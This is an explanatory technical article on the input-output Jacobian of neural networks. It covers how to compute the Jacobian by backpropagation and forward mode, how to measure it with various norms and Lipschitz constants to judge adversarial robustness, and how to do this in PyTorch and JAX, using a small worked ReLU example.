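# The input-output Jacobian of a neural network: computing it by backpropagation and using its size to judge robustness

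## The Jacobian of a network and how its size is measured

The input-output Jacobian of a neural network is the matrix of partial derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one input changes and the other inputs stay fixed. The Jacobian is a standard object in multivariable calculus, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Carl Gustav Jacob Jacobi. In machine learning, it measures how sensitive a network's outputs are to changes in its inputs. Researchers use its size to judge how easily an attacker could fool the network, and sometimes to predict how accurate the network will be on data it was not trained on.

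A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, usually adds a vector of constants (the biases), and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses a two-layer example to show that the nonlinear step is necessary because the two layers would otherwise reduce to one linear map. A popular choice of nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A hidden unit is "on" when the number entering its ReLU is positive and "off" otherwise.

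In a classifier the last layer has no ReLU. Its outputs are the logits, one raw score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive probabilities that add up to 1, where the probability of class c is exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, after training, to make the network misclassify it. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a toy network trained to round two inputs between 0 and 1 to the nearest whole number and compute their logical AND. The network outputs 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43), although both points round to (1, 0), for which the right answer is 0. The output rises with an average slope of 14 between these points, but it is almost flat near the edge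 where the second input is 0. Because the same network is fragile at one input and steady at another, sensitivity has to be measured at a particular input.

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, start from the expansion that makes the Jacobian the natural measure. Write f(x) for the logits at input x, and δ for a small change to the input. Then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

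where J(x) is the input-output Jacobian. It has C rows, one per class, and d columns, one per input number, and the entry in row c and column i is the derivative of logit c with respect to input i. The error in the approximation shrinks like the square of δ, so for small enough changes J(x) alone governs what happens to the logits. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images, J(x) is a 10 × 784 matrix, and there is a different one for every image.

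### A network small enough to work by hand

This example uses a network with two inputs, three hidden ReLU units, two logits and no biases. The first weight matrix, W₁, has rows (1, 2), (3, −1) and (−2, 1). The second, W₂, has rows (1, −1, 2) and (0, 2, 1). The input is x = (1, 1).

The inputs to the three ReLUs are 1 + 2 = 3, 3 − 1 = 2 and −2 + 1 = −1. The third unit is off, so the hidden values are (3, 2, 0). The logits are 3 − 2 = 1 and 2·2 = 4, so the network predicts class 2. The margin, which is the predicted class's logit minus the highest other logit, is 4 − 1 = 3.

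To get J at this input, substitute. With the third unit off, the hidden values near x are h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and h₂ = 3x₁ − x₂, so

z₁ = h₁ − h₂ = −2x₁ + 3x₂

z₂ = 2h₂ = 6x₁ − 2x₂

and J can be read straight off the coefficients: its rows are (−2, 3) and (6, −2). Substitution is hopeless for a network of realistic size, where a backward pass does the work instead, but here it leaves nothing hidden. If x₁ goes up by 0.1, J predicts that the logits change by −0.2 and +0.6, to (0.8, 4.6). Running the network at (1.1, 1) gives exactly (0.8, 4.6).

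The agreement is exact because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. While the same units stay on, the network is a fixed linear function (plus a constant if there are biases), and J does not change. Inputs that share an on/off pattern form a linear region. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, label each region by writing 1 for each unit that is on and 0 for each that is off, so the label for x = (1, 1) is 110. Its region is the wedge where x₁ is positive and x₂ lies between −x₁/2 and 2x₁. The nearest boundary, where the third unit switches on, is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 away from x, and the expansion is exact up to that distance.

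### From four numbers to one

One can examine the entries of J individually. Hanada describes plotting the absolute derivatives of a class score as an image, called a saliency map, to see which pixels a prediction depends on. To judge robustness, one usually needs a single number, and the several ways to reduce J to one give different values.

Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that stay perpendicular after multiplication, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches them. In two dimensions, the matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. The singular values of J are also the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, so they can be found by hand. In the example, JᵀJ has rows (40, −18) and (−18, 13). Its eigenvalues add up to 53 and multiply to 196, so they are 49 and 4, and the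 singular values of J are 7 and 2.

We can check the directions by multiplying J by (2, −1), which gives (−7, 14). This is 7 times (−1, 2), which has the same length as (2, −1), so J stretches the unit direction (2, −1)/√5 sevenfold. The perpendicular vector (1, 2) goes to (4, 2), which is twice as long. A step along (2, −1)/√5 raises the class-2 logit and lowers the class-1 logit, and a step the opposite way does the reverse. An attacker would want the logits to move in opposite directions like this.

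The spectral norm of J is its largest singular value, here 7. A small step in the input can move the logits by at most seven times the step's length. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, √(4 + 9 + 36 + 4) = √53 ≈ 7.28. It also equals the square root of the sum of squared singular values, √(49 + 4), so it is never smaller than the spectral norm.

The Frobenius norm describes average sensitivity, even though it is the larger of the two numbers. Novak and colleagues derive this by adding Gaussian noise of variance ε to every input coordinate. The expected squared change in the output is then ε times the squared Frobenius norm, or 53ε here. For a step of length 1 in a random direction, the mean squared stretch is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of inputs. In the example this is 26.5, so a typical stretch is about 5.1, compared with a worst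 case of 7.

The gap between the worst input direction and a typical random one is small with two inputs but large with images. An MNIST Jacobian has at most ten nonzero singular values, so the square of the largest is at least a tenth of the squared Frobenius norm, while the squared stretch along a random direction averages only 1/784 of it. The Jacobian therefore stretches the worst direction at least √78.4 ≈ 8.9 times as much as a typical random one, whatever the network. This explains much of why a network can tolerate random noise but fail against a chosen perturbation of the same length.

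Both norms measure the input change δ by its Euclidean length, or 2-norm. Attackers often work under a different constraint, for instance that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount. This limits the ∞-norm of δ, which is its largest absolute entry. Other constraints limit the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute entries. The p-to-q operator norm of J covers all these cases. It is the largest q-norm of Jδ over all δ with p-norm 1. The spectral norm is the 2-to-2 case.

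| Input norm | Output norm | How to find it | Value for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | largest singular value | 7 |
| ∞ | ∞ | largest row sum of absolute entries | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | largest column sum of absolute entries | 8 |
| 1 | ∞ | largest absolute entry | 6 |
| 2 | ∞ | longest row | 6.32 |
| ∞ | 2 | try every pattern of +1 and −1 as input | 9.43 |
| ∞ | 1 | try every pattern of +1 and −1 as input | 13 |

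The measured size of this one matrix ranges from 6 to 13 depending on the norm, so a reported "Jacobian norm" is hard to interpret without knowing which norm was used. Inequalities relate the different norms. For square matrices, Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that every p-to-p norm is at most a weighted geometric mean of the largest column sum and the largest row sum. Both sums are 8 in the example, so the spectral norm cannot exceed 8.

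### Lipschitz constants

Unlike J(x), which is defined at a single point, a Lipschitz constant is defined over a set of points. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of points in the set. The constant is local when the set is a neighbourhood of some input, and global when the set contains all inputs. Like the operator norm, it depends on the norms used to measure the input and output changes.

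For a smooth function, as Nair recounts, the global Lipschitz constant in a p-norm is the supremum of the Jacobian's p-to-p norm over all inputs. As a neighbourhood of x shrinks to x, the local Lipschitz constant approaches the norm of J(x).

The result extends to ReLU networks, even though their derivative does not exist on the boundaries between linear regions. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, prove a version for any Lipschitz function with several outputs and any pair of norms. At a boundary they replace J with the generalized Jacobian, the set of limits of the Jacobians at nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of those limits. *LipBaB* (2021) points out that a norm is convex, so its maximum over this set occurs at an extreme point. The extreme points are Jacobians from neighbouring regions, so a search for the largest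 norm can skip the boundaries.

For the example network the search is short. The three hidden units switch along three lines through the origin, which cut the plane into six wedges. Going anticlockwise from the wedge that contains x:

| Units on | Rows of J | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (contains x) | (−2, 3) and (6, −2) | 7 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (−6, 5) and (4, −1) | 8.68 |
| 1 and 3 | (−3, 4) and (−2, 1) | 5.40 |
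| 3 | (−4, 2) and (−2, 1) | 5 |
| none | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (−3, 1) and (6, −2) | 7.07 |

The global Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm is 8.68, and the network reaches it only in a narrow region about eight degrees wide. Over a disc of radius 0.4 around x, the local constant is 7 because the whole disc lies in one region. Over a disc of radius 0.5, it is 8.68 because the larger disc overlaps the narrow region.

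Six regions are easy to list, but real networks have far too many. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, Jordan and Dimakis show that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of an arbitrary ReLU network in the 1-norm or the ∞-norm to within a factor that grows almost linearly with the network's size. Their exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. But the norm of J at a given input is easy to compute, so most empirical studies measure it at many test inputs and average the results.

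### Logits, probabilities and loss

So far "the output" has meant the logits. Two other derivatives with respect to the input are common in the literature, often under the same name, and their sizes can differ by more than a factor of ten at the same point.

The Jacobian of the probabilities includes the softmax step. By the chain rule it is S·J, where S is the Jacobian of softmax and J is the Jacobian of the logits. Nair gives the diagonal entries of S as p_c(1 − p_c) and the off-diagonal entries as −p_c·p_k. In the example, the logits (1, 4) become probabilities of about 0.047 and 0.953. Their product is 0.0452, so S is 0.0452 times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first row of S·J is therefore 0.0452 times the first row of J minus the second. That difference is (−8, 5), which gives (−0.361, 0.226). The second row of S·J is the negative of the first, (0.361, −0.226). The Frobenius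 norm of S·J is about 0.60, a twelfth of the 7.28 found for the logits.

By Nair's main theorem, the p-to-p norm of S is at most 1/2 for every p, where many earlier papers had assumed a bound of 1. The probability Jacobian is therefore at most half as large as J in any such norm. It shrinks much more when the network is confident. For example, doubling every entry of W₂ changes the logits at x to (2, 8). The predicted class stays the same at every input and the Frobenius norm of J doubles to 14.6, but the norm of the probability Jacobian at x falls from 0.60 to 0.066. Which of two networks has the larger Jacobian can therefore depend on whether one measures J or the probability Jacobian.

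The other is the loss gradient, the derivative of the training loss with respect to the input. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the logits is p − y, where y has a 1 in the correct class and zeros elsewhere, so by the chain rule the loss gradient is (p − y)ᵀJ. This is a vector of d numbers, a weighted sum of the rows of J. Unlike the two Jacobians, it depends on the label. If class 2 is correct, the loss gradient in the example is 0.047·(−8, 5) = (−0.379, 0.237), with length 0.45. If class 1 is correct, so that the network is confidently wrong, it is 0.953·(8, −5) = (7.62, −4.76), with length 8.99.

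The multiplier in front is 1 minus the probability of the correct class. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) isolates this factor for language models and points out that it pushes the cross-entropy gradient towards zero as the model grows confident. That work differentiates with respect to the model's parameters, but the factor comes from the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, so it is the same when differentiating with respect to the input. A tiny loss gradient may therefore mean only that the network is confident.

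The size of the logit Jacobian can also mislead, because it can change while the network's probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. In the example, adding 10x₁ to both logits, which takes two extra hidden units, changes the rows of J to (8, 3) and (16, −2) and raises its Frobenius norm from 7.28 to 18.2. Every probability, prediction and loss gradient stays the same. The difference between the rows is still (−8, 5), so the addition changes the raw norm of J but not any measure based on differences between logits.

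Which derivative to use depends on what one wants to know:

- How far must the input move before the predicted class changes? That calls for the rows of J, or rather their differences, set against the margin.
- How much do the reported probabilities wobble under small noise? The probability Jacobian gives this directly, and it needs no labels. Novak and colleagues chose it for their study of accuracy on unseen data after finding the logit version less predictive.
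- Which small change raises the loss fastest on an example whose label is known? The loss gradient points that way, and many attacks follow it.

The same algebra applies when the "input" is a vector inside the network. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) takes the Jacobian of a language model's next-token probabilities with respect to the hidden state, the vector from which the model computes them, and uses the Jacobian's Frobenius norm to measure overall sensitivity.

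Training uses a different derivative from these. It adjusts the weights, so it needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights while the inputs stay fixed. Papernot and colleagues, who call their Jacobian the "forward derivative", note two differences from the usual training gradients: they differentiate the network's output instead of its cost, and with respect to input features instead of parameters. Hanada's formulas for a two-layer network show the second difference. When a hidden unit is on, its derivative with respect to an input is the weight on that input, and its derivative with respect to that weight is the input.

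In the example, the second hidden unit is 3x₁ − x₂ and the class-2 logit is twice that. The derivative of this logit with respect to x₁ is 2·3 = 6, the entry already found in J. The logit's derivative with respect to the weight 3 is 2·x₁ = 2. If the input moves from (1, 1) to (2, 2), which lies in the same linear region, the derivative with respect to the weight doubles to 4, while the entry of J is still 6.

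## Computing the Jacobian layer by layer

One backward pass through the network can compute the derivatives with respect to both the weights and the inputs. This works because a network is a chain of simple steps, and by the chain rule its derivative is the product of the steps' derivative matrices.

### The product formula

Number the layers from 1 to L, and write h₀ for the input x. Layer l takes the vector h_(l−1) from the layer before it and computes

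a_l = W_l h_(l−1) + b_l

h_l = φ(a_l)

where W_l holds the weights, b_l holds the biases and φ is the nonlinear function, which acts on each entry separately. The entries of a_l are the layer's pre-activations. The last layer has no φ, so the logits are a_L.

Suppose h_(l−1) changes by a small vector δ. Then a_l changes by W_l δ, and the bias drops out because it is the same before and after. The nonlinear function multiplies each entry of this change by its own slope at that entry's pre-activation. Put these slopes on the diagonal of a square matrix D_l, with zeros everywhere else, and the whole layer multiplies the change by D_l W_l. Following the change all the way from the input to the logits gives

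J(x) = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) … D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

The first layer is on the right because it acts first. The weight matrices are the same for every input, so J varies with x only through the D matrices. The biases affect J only by shifting the pre-activations at which the slopes are evaluated.

For ReLU, each diagonal entry of D is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2021), in *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks*, use the same diagonal matrices for other piecewise linear functions and change only the entry for a negative pre-activation. That entry is a small positive number for the leaky ReLU and −1 for the absolute value. For a smooth function such as tanh, the entry is 1 − tanh²(a), which varies continuously with the input, so a tanh network has no linear regions and its J changes, at least slightly, almost everywhere.

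In the worked example D₁ has the diagonal (1, 1, 0), and J = W₂D₁W₁. Multiplying out a single entry shows what the product does. The derivative of the class-1 logit with respect to x₁ is

1·1·1 + (−1)·1·3 + 2·0·(−2) = −2

Each path from x₁ to the logit contributes one term, the product of the weights and slopes along that path. The third path's term is zero because the unit on that path is off.

Summing over paths one at a time would be very slow in a larger network. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and 10 logits, J has 7,840 entries, each a sum over 256 × 256 = 65,536 paths. Computing them path by path would take about a billion multiplications. Matrix multiplication shares work between overlapping paths and needs 2.66 million multiplications in the better of the two possible orders.

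### The backward pass

Backpropagation evaluates the product from the left, starting at the outputs. To compute one row of J:

1. Run the network forward at x and store the pre-activations of every hidden layer. For ReLU the on/off pattern is enough.
2. Pick a class c. Start with the row vector g that has a 1 in position c and 0 elsewhere.
3. Replace g with gW_L.
4. Go through the hidden layers from L−1 down to 1. At layer l, multiply each entry of g by the slope of φ at the matching stored pre-activation, then replace g with gW_l.
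5. The vector g is now row c of J. For another row, go back to step 2 and reuse the stored values.

To get all the rows together, start with the C × C identity matrix in place of g. Every step stays the same, with a matrix of C rows where there was a single row. For the example at x = (1, 1) the two rows develop like this:

| Step | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
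| Multiply by W₂ | (1, −1, 2) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Scale by the slopes (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Multiply by W₁ | (−2, 3) | (6, −2) |

The last step for class 1 is 1·(1, 2) − 1·(3, −1) = (−2, 3). Stacking the results gives J = [[−2, 3], [6, −2]], the matrix that substitution gave earlier.

The backward pass can start from any row vector v, not just one that picks out a single class. It returns vJ, a weighted sum of the rows of J, called a vector-Jacobian product (VJP). Starting with (−1, 1) returns (8, −5), the gradient of the margin, without computing either row separately. Starting with p − y, the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, returns the loss gradient. An attacker who follows the loss gradient therefore needs only one backward pass per step, whether the classifier has ten classes or a thousand.

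Training and robustness measurement use the vectors in the same table differently. The vector (0, 2, 0) in the class-2 column holds the derivatives of that logit with respect to the three pre-activations. The derivative with respect to a first-layer weight is the entry for its hidden unit times the input that the weight acts on. Multiplying the vector by W₁ instead gives the derivatives with respect to the inputs, (6, −2). Ordinary training can skip this multiplication because it doesn't adjust the inputs.

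The backward pass is older than its use in neural networks. In 1960 and 1961 Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson, working on optimal control, passed derivatives back from each stage of a process to the one before it, using the full Jacobian matrix of each stage. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method, now called reverse-mode automatic differentiation, in a 1976 paper on how rounding errors build up in a calculation. Paul Werbos, who had worked on the idea since his doctoral research in the early 1970s, applied it to multilayer networks in 1982. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known with a 1986 paper in *Nature*, which used it to train the weights. Christopher Bishop's textbook *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition* (1995) has a section on the input-output Jacobian. As in the steps above, Bishop starts the recursion at each output instead of at the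 error. He recommends the Jacobian as a measure of how errors in the inputs carry through to the outputs.

### One pass per output or one per input

The multiplication can also start from the right, at the inputs. In the example, the column (1, 0) represents a change in x₁ alone. Multiplying it by W₁ gives (1, 3, −2), scaling by the slopes gives (1, 3, 0), and multiplying by W₂ gives (−2, 6), which is the first column of J. This method is called forward mode, and R. E. Wengert introduced it in 1964. Starting from any column u gives Ju, a Jacobian-vector product (JVP).

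A backward pass computes how one chosen output responds to every input, while a forward-mode pass computes how every output responds to one chosen input, so computing the full J takes C backward passes or d forward-mode passes. *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) reports that the time to compute the whole matrix grows as the time for one function evaluation multiplied by the number of outputs in reverse mode, or by the number of inputs in forward mode. According to *The Autodiff Cookbook*, the guide to derivatives for Google's numerical library JAX, a single product in either mode takes about three times the arithmetic of a plain evaluation, including the evaluation itself. Further products at the same input each take about as much arithmetic as one evaluation.

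For the digit classifier with layers of 784, 256, 256 and 10, the multiplications are easy to count. Working from the output side, the 10 × 256 matrix W₃ first multiplies the 256 × 256 matrix W₂, which takes 10·256·256 = 655,360 multiplications. The 10 × 256 result then multiplies W₁, which takes 10·256·784 = 2,007,040. The total is 2.66 million. Working from the input side, W₂ first multiplies W₁, at a cost of 256·256·784 ≈ 51.4 million, and the last step brings the total to 53.4 million. (Both counts leave out the scaling by D, which for ReLU only sets some entries to zero.)

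Forward mode needs 78 times as many passes as reverse mode here but only 20 times as much computation, because each forward-mode pass takes less work. Its first step only reads a column off W₁, by far the largest matrix, whereas every backward pass has to multiply by W₁. The difference in computation widens with the size of the network. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) shows that if the input and all hidden layers have width n and the number of outputs stays fixed, the computation grows as n² in reverse mode and as n³ in forward mode.

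Measured times follow the same pattern, but they differ by less than the number of passes does. The PyTorch tutorial *Jacobians, Hessians, hvp, vhp, and more* times both modes on a single tanh layer. With 2,048 inputs and 32 outputs, reverse mode took 0.47 milliseconds and forward mode took 6.97. With 32 inputs and 2,048 outputs, forward mode took 0.72 milliseconds and reverse mode took 8.44. (The tutorial's captions for these two benchmarks are swapped, as the dimensions in its code show.) The number of passes differs by a factor of 64 in both cases, but the times differ only by factors of about 15 and 12, probably because the library runs the passes together as one batch, which parallel hardware handles efficiently.

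Classifiers nearly always have far more inputs than classes, so reverse mode is the normal choice for computing J. But J can still be very large. Networks for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly take colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. J then has about 150 million entries and takes up 0.6 GB in 32-bit numbers. Computing it takes 1,000 backward passes, compared with 150,528 passes in forward mode. Storing it for all 50,000 validation images would take 30 TB, so studies of networks this large usually estimate a norm from a few products of J with vectors, without forming J itself.

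### What the backward pass has to store

Reverse mode saves arithmetic but uses more memory. It uses the slopes in the reverse of the order in which the forward pass computes them, so it has to store them until the backward pass. In the worst case, as *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) notes, the storage grows in proportion to the number of operations in the function. Forward mode can compute each slope, use it and discard it, so its memory use does not grow with depth.

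For the small digit classifier, backpropagation stores only 512 pre-activations, or 2 kilobytes. Image networks need far more memory. One convolutional layer with 64 channels at 224 × 224 resolution produces 3.2 million numbers per image, or 12.8 megabytes, and a deep network has dozens of layers, though most work at lower resolution. If memory runs short, a program can store the values for only some layers and recompute the others when the backward pass reaches them. This technique, called checkpointing or rematerialisation, requires extra forward computation.

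Computing all the rows at once adds a second memory requirement, which can be much larger than the first. At the 64-channel layer, the backward pass carries a vector of 3.2 million numbers for each class. For 1,000 classes, these vectors take up 12.8 GB, about twenty times the size of the finished J. Computing the rows in groups of 50 reduces this to 0.64 GB, and the stored slopes can be reused for all twenty groups.

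### The cheapest order

Multiplying the layer Jacobians in another order can take fewer multiplications than working from either end. For example, an autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input through a narrow middle layer. If its layers have widths 784, 256, 32, 256 and 784, working from either end takes 170 million multiplications, while multiplying the two halves separately and joining them at the 32-unit layer takes 32.5 million. The second order takes fewer because its intermediate products are only 32 × 784 and 784 × 32.

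For a plain chain of matrices, dynamic programming quickly finds the best order of multiplication. *Accumulating Jacobians as chained sparse matrix products* builds on this idea and cuts the number of operations by a factor of three or more. But many networks are not chains, since a layer's output may go to several later layers. In the general problem, the computation is a graph with a point for every intermediate value and an edge for every local derivative. We eliminate an intermediate value by connecting everything that feeds directly into it to everything that uses it, and multiplying the derivatives along each connection. If a value has three incoming edges and five outgoing ones, this takes 15 multiplications. When only inputs and outputs remain, the derivatives on the edges between them are the entries of J.

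Forward mode eliminates the values nearest the inputs first, and reverse mode those nearest the outputs. Every order gives the same J, but the number of multiplications differs because each elimination can add edges between the remaining points. Naumann proved in *Optimal Jacobian accumulation is NP-complete* (2008) that finding the least number of multiplications is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. His proof relied on graphs in which some local derivatives are algebraically related, for instance equal, which left open whether the problem is hard without such relations. Bentert, Crane and colleagues showed in *Structural Optimal Jacobian Accumulation and Minimum Edge Count are NP-Complete* (2025) that finding the elimination order with the fewest multiplications is also NP-hard when the derivatives are independent.

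In *An Evaluation of Vertex Elimination Strategies for Algorithmic Differentiation*, Crane, Drange and colleagues (2026) prove that reverse mode takes at most the minimum computation multiplied by twice the number of outputs. For forward mode, the multiplier is twice the number of inputs. Both bounds are tight, so for a ten-class classifier, reverse mode is only guaranteed to stay within 20 times the minimum. The typical excess is much smaller. On 47 graphs for which they could find the true minimum, reverse mode took 1.24 times the minimum on average and forward mode 1.63 times. On the eight of those graphs that came from functions written in JAX, the averages were 1.05 for reverse mode and 2.77 for forward mode.

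These graphs have at most a few hundred points, far fewer than any practical network, and the comparison is in multiplications rather than time on real hardware. Still, a classifier with few outputs suits reverse mode, and a 5% saving in multiplications would not justify searching for a better order. The search is more worthwhile for a network with as many outputs as inputs and a narrow middle.

### Convolutions, skip connections, softmax and normalisation

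So far every layer has been a full weight matrix followed by a simple nonlinearity. The same procedure works for other layers as long as each has a rule for turning the row vector g at its output into the row vector at its input.

| Layer | Output | Row vector passed back |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution (stride 1) | filter slid over the input | flipped filter slid over g, with zeros added at the ends |
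| Residual block | h + F(h) | g + gJ_F |
| Softmax | p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k) | p_c(g_c − Σ_k g_k p_k) |
| Batch normalisation, test time | γ_i(h_i − μ_i)/s_i + β_i | g_i γ_i/s_i |
| Layer normalisation | γ_i ĥ_i + β_i, where ĥ_i = (h_i − μ)/s | (u_i − mean(u) − ĥ_i·mean(uĥ))/s, where u_i = g_i γ_i |

A convolution computes each output from a small patch of the input and uses the same few weights at every position. It is still a linear map. Balestriero and Baraniuk treat it as an ordinary weight matrix with a repeating structure. For example, sliding the filter (2, −1) along four inputs gives three outputs, and the matrix has rows (2, −1, 0, 0), (0, 2, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 2, −1). Multiplying g = (g₁, g₂, g₃) by this matrix gives

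(2g₁, 2g₂ − g₁, 2g₃ − g₂, −g₃)

which is again a convolution, with the filter reversed. Software therefore never builds the large matrix, which would consist almost entirely of zeros.

In a residual block, a skip connection adds the block's input h to F(h), the output of the layers inside it. The block's Jacobian is I + J_F, where I is the identity matrix and J_F is the Jacobian of those inner layers. The backward pass sends one copy of g along the skip connection and another through the inner layers, then adds the results. Two blocks in a row give (I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁. The identity term remains however many blocks there are, so the product does not shrink to zero even if every J_F is small. The backward pass also sums contributions wherever else one value is used in several places. For instance, the attention layers of a language model use each hidden vector in three ways,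 so there are three contributions to sum.

Computing the Jacobian of the probabilities adds only one step at the start, the softmax rule. In the example, p is about (0.047, 0.953). If g starts as (1, 0), the sum Σ_k g_k p_k is 0.047 and the rule gives (0.0452, −0.0452). Continuing through W₂, the slopes and W₁ gives (−0.361, 0.226), the first row of the probability Jacobian found earlier. The rule takes a number of operations proportional to C, rather than the C² needed to multiply by the full C × C softmax matrix.

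Normalisation layers shift and rescale the values inside a network to keep them in a steady range. Batch normalisation does this with a mean μ_i and a spread s_i for each unit. At test time these are fixed numbers from training, so the layer only rescales each entry, and one can absorb it into the neighbouring weight matrix. During training, the layer computes μ_i and s_i from the current batch, so an example's logits depend on the other images in the batch. Balestriero and Baraniuk therefore count batch normalisation as piecewise linear only at test time.

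Layer normalisation computes its mean and spread from the entries of a single example, so examples do not mix, but the rule has two correction terms. Adding a constant to every entry of h leaves the output the same, and so does multiplying every entry's distance from the mean by a common positive factor. (The second holds only approximately in practical versions, which add a small constant inside s to avoid division by zero.) The layer's Jacobian must therefore give zero in both directions, and the correction terms achieve this by subtracting the two means. Dividing by s also makes the layer very sensitive when the entries of h are nearly equal.

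### Code for PyTorch and JAX

Nobody has to program these rules by hand for standard layers. PyTorch and JAX have a backward rule for each basic operation and chain the rules together automatically. In both libraries `jacrev` computes J in reverse mode, `jacfwd` computes it in forward mode, and `vmap` turns a function of one example into a function of a whole batch. This PyTorch code uses the worked example:

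```python
import torch
from torch.func import jacrev, jacfwd, vmap

W1 = torch.tensor([[1., 2.], [3., -1.], [-2., 1.]])
W2 = torch.tensor([[1., -1., 2.], [0., 2., 1.]])

def f(x):                        # one input vector to two logits
    return W2 @ torch.relu(W1 @ x)

x = torch.tensor([1., 1.])
jacrev(f)(x)                     # [[-2, 3], [6, -2]], by rows
jacfwd(f)(x)                     # the same matrix, by columns

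X = torch.tensor([[1., 1.], [2., 2.], [-1., 1.]])
vmap(jacrev(f))(X)               # shape (3, 2, 2): one J per example
```

The first two matrices in the batch are identical because (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie in the same linear region. The third, at (−1, 1), is [[−3, 4], [−2, 1]].

The JAX version is nearly the same, and the last two lines show what `jacrev` does internally:

```python
import jax
import jax.numpy as jnp

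W1 = jnp.array([[1., 2.], [3., -1.], [-2., 1.]])
W2 = jnp.array([[1., -1., 2.], [0., 2., 1.]])

def f(x):
    return W2 @ jax.nn.relu(W1 @ x)

x = jnp.array([1., 1.])
X = jnp.array([[1., 1.], [2., 2.], [-1., 1.]])
jax.jacrev(f)(x)
jax.vmap(jax.jacrev(f))(X)

logits, backward = jax.vjp(f, x)         # forward pass; keeps the slopes
J, = jax.vmap(backward)(jnp.eye(2))      # one row of the identity per class
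```

Here `vjp` runs the network forward and returns a function that performs the backward pass for any starting vector. `vmap` applies that function to all the rows of the identity matrix at once, as in the hand calculation. In one of JAX's timings, 128 backward passes took 71.8 milliseconds in a loop and 3.5 milliseconds when batched with `vmap`. According to the JAX guide, `jacrev` is the better choice when there are more inputs than outputs, and `jacfwd` is better when there are more outputs and probably has a slight edge when the numbers are close.

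Older PyTorch code often calls `torch.autograd.functional.jacobian` or loops over the classes with `torch.autograd.grad`. Both still work, but `vmap` and the other `torch.func` transforms may fail on code that contains either call. PyTorch's *UX Limitations* names `jacrev` and `jacfwd` as the replacements.

A trained image classifier usually expects a batch of images, even if the batch has only one member, so the function has to add that dimension and then remove it:

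```python
model.eval()

def f(image):                    # one image, no batch dimension
    return model(image.unsqueeze(0)).squeeze(0)

J = jacrev(f, chunk_size=50)(image).flatten(1)
```

For an ImageNet network, J has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. The `chunk_size` argument of PyTorch's `jacrev` function sets how many rows to compute at a time, and a value of 1 computes them one by one. The function's reference page, *torch.func.jacrev*, suggests setting `chunk_size` if memory runs out. It also warns about `torch.no_grad()`, which switches off the recording of derivatives. Putting the call to `jacrev` inside a `no_grad` block doesn't change the result, but if the block is inside `f`, PyTorch treats whatever is computed there as a constant.

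The call to `model.eval()` puts the network in test mode, which keeps dropout and batch normalisation from making `vmap` fail. Dropout switches off random units during training, and `vmap` by default raises an error on random operations. Batch normalisation updates its running averages during training, which can also make `vmap` fail. PyTorch's *Patching Batch Norm* explains that in test mode the averages stay fixed and `vmap` works. Test mode is also the right setting for judging robustness, because the network will run in that mode when it is used.

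Applying `jacrev` directly to a function `f` that takes a whole batch also wastes memory, because the result contains the derivative of every example's logits with respect to every example's pixels. For 64 MNIST digits, this is an array of 64 × 10 × 64 × 784, or about 32 million numbers, and all but about half a million are zero when the examples do not interact. If `f` is written for a single example, `vmap(jacrev(f))` computes only the derivatives of each example's logits with respect to its own pixels.

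PyTorch's tutorial also gives a shortcut that needs no `vmap` over the batch. It sums each class's logits over the batch and differentiates the C totals with respect to all the inputs. If each example's logits depend only on its own pixels, the derivative of a class total with respect to one example's pixels is the matching row of that example's Jacobian. Ten backward passes then give the Jacobians of all 64 digits.

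The shortcut of summing over the batch works only if each example's logits depend on that example alone. In the PyTorch forum thread *How to calculate Jacobians for a batch*, a user asked about a model whose attention layers mixed the examples, and was told that summing is not allowed in that case. Batch normalisation in training mode causes the same problem. The code still runs and returns an array of the right shape, but each row also includes the example's effect on the logits of all the others.

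## Checking that the computed Jacobian is right

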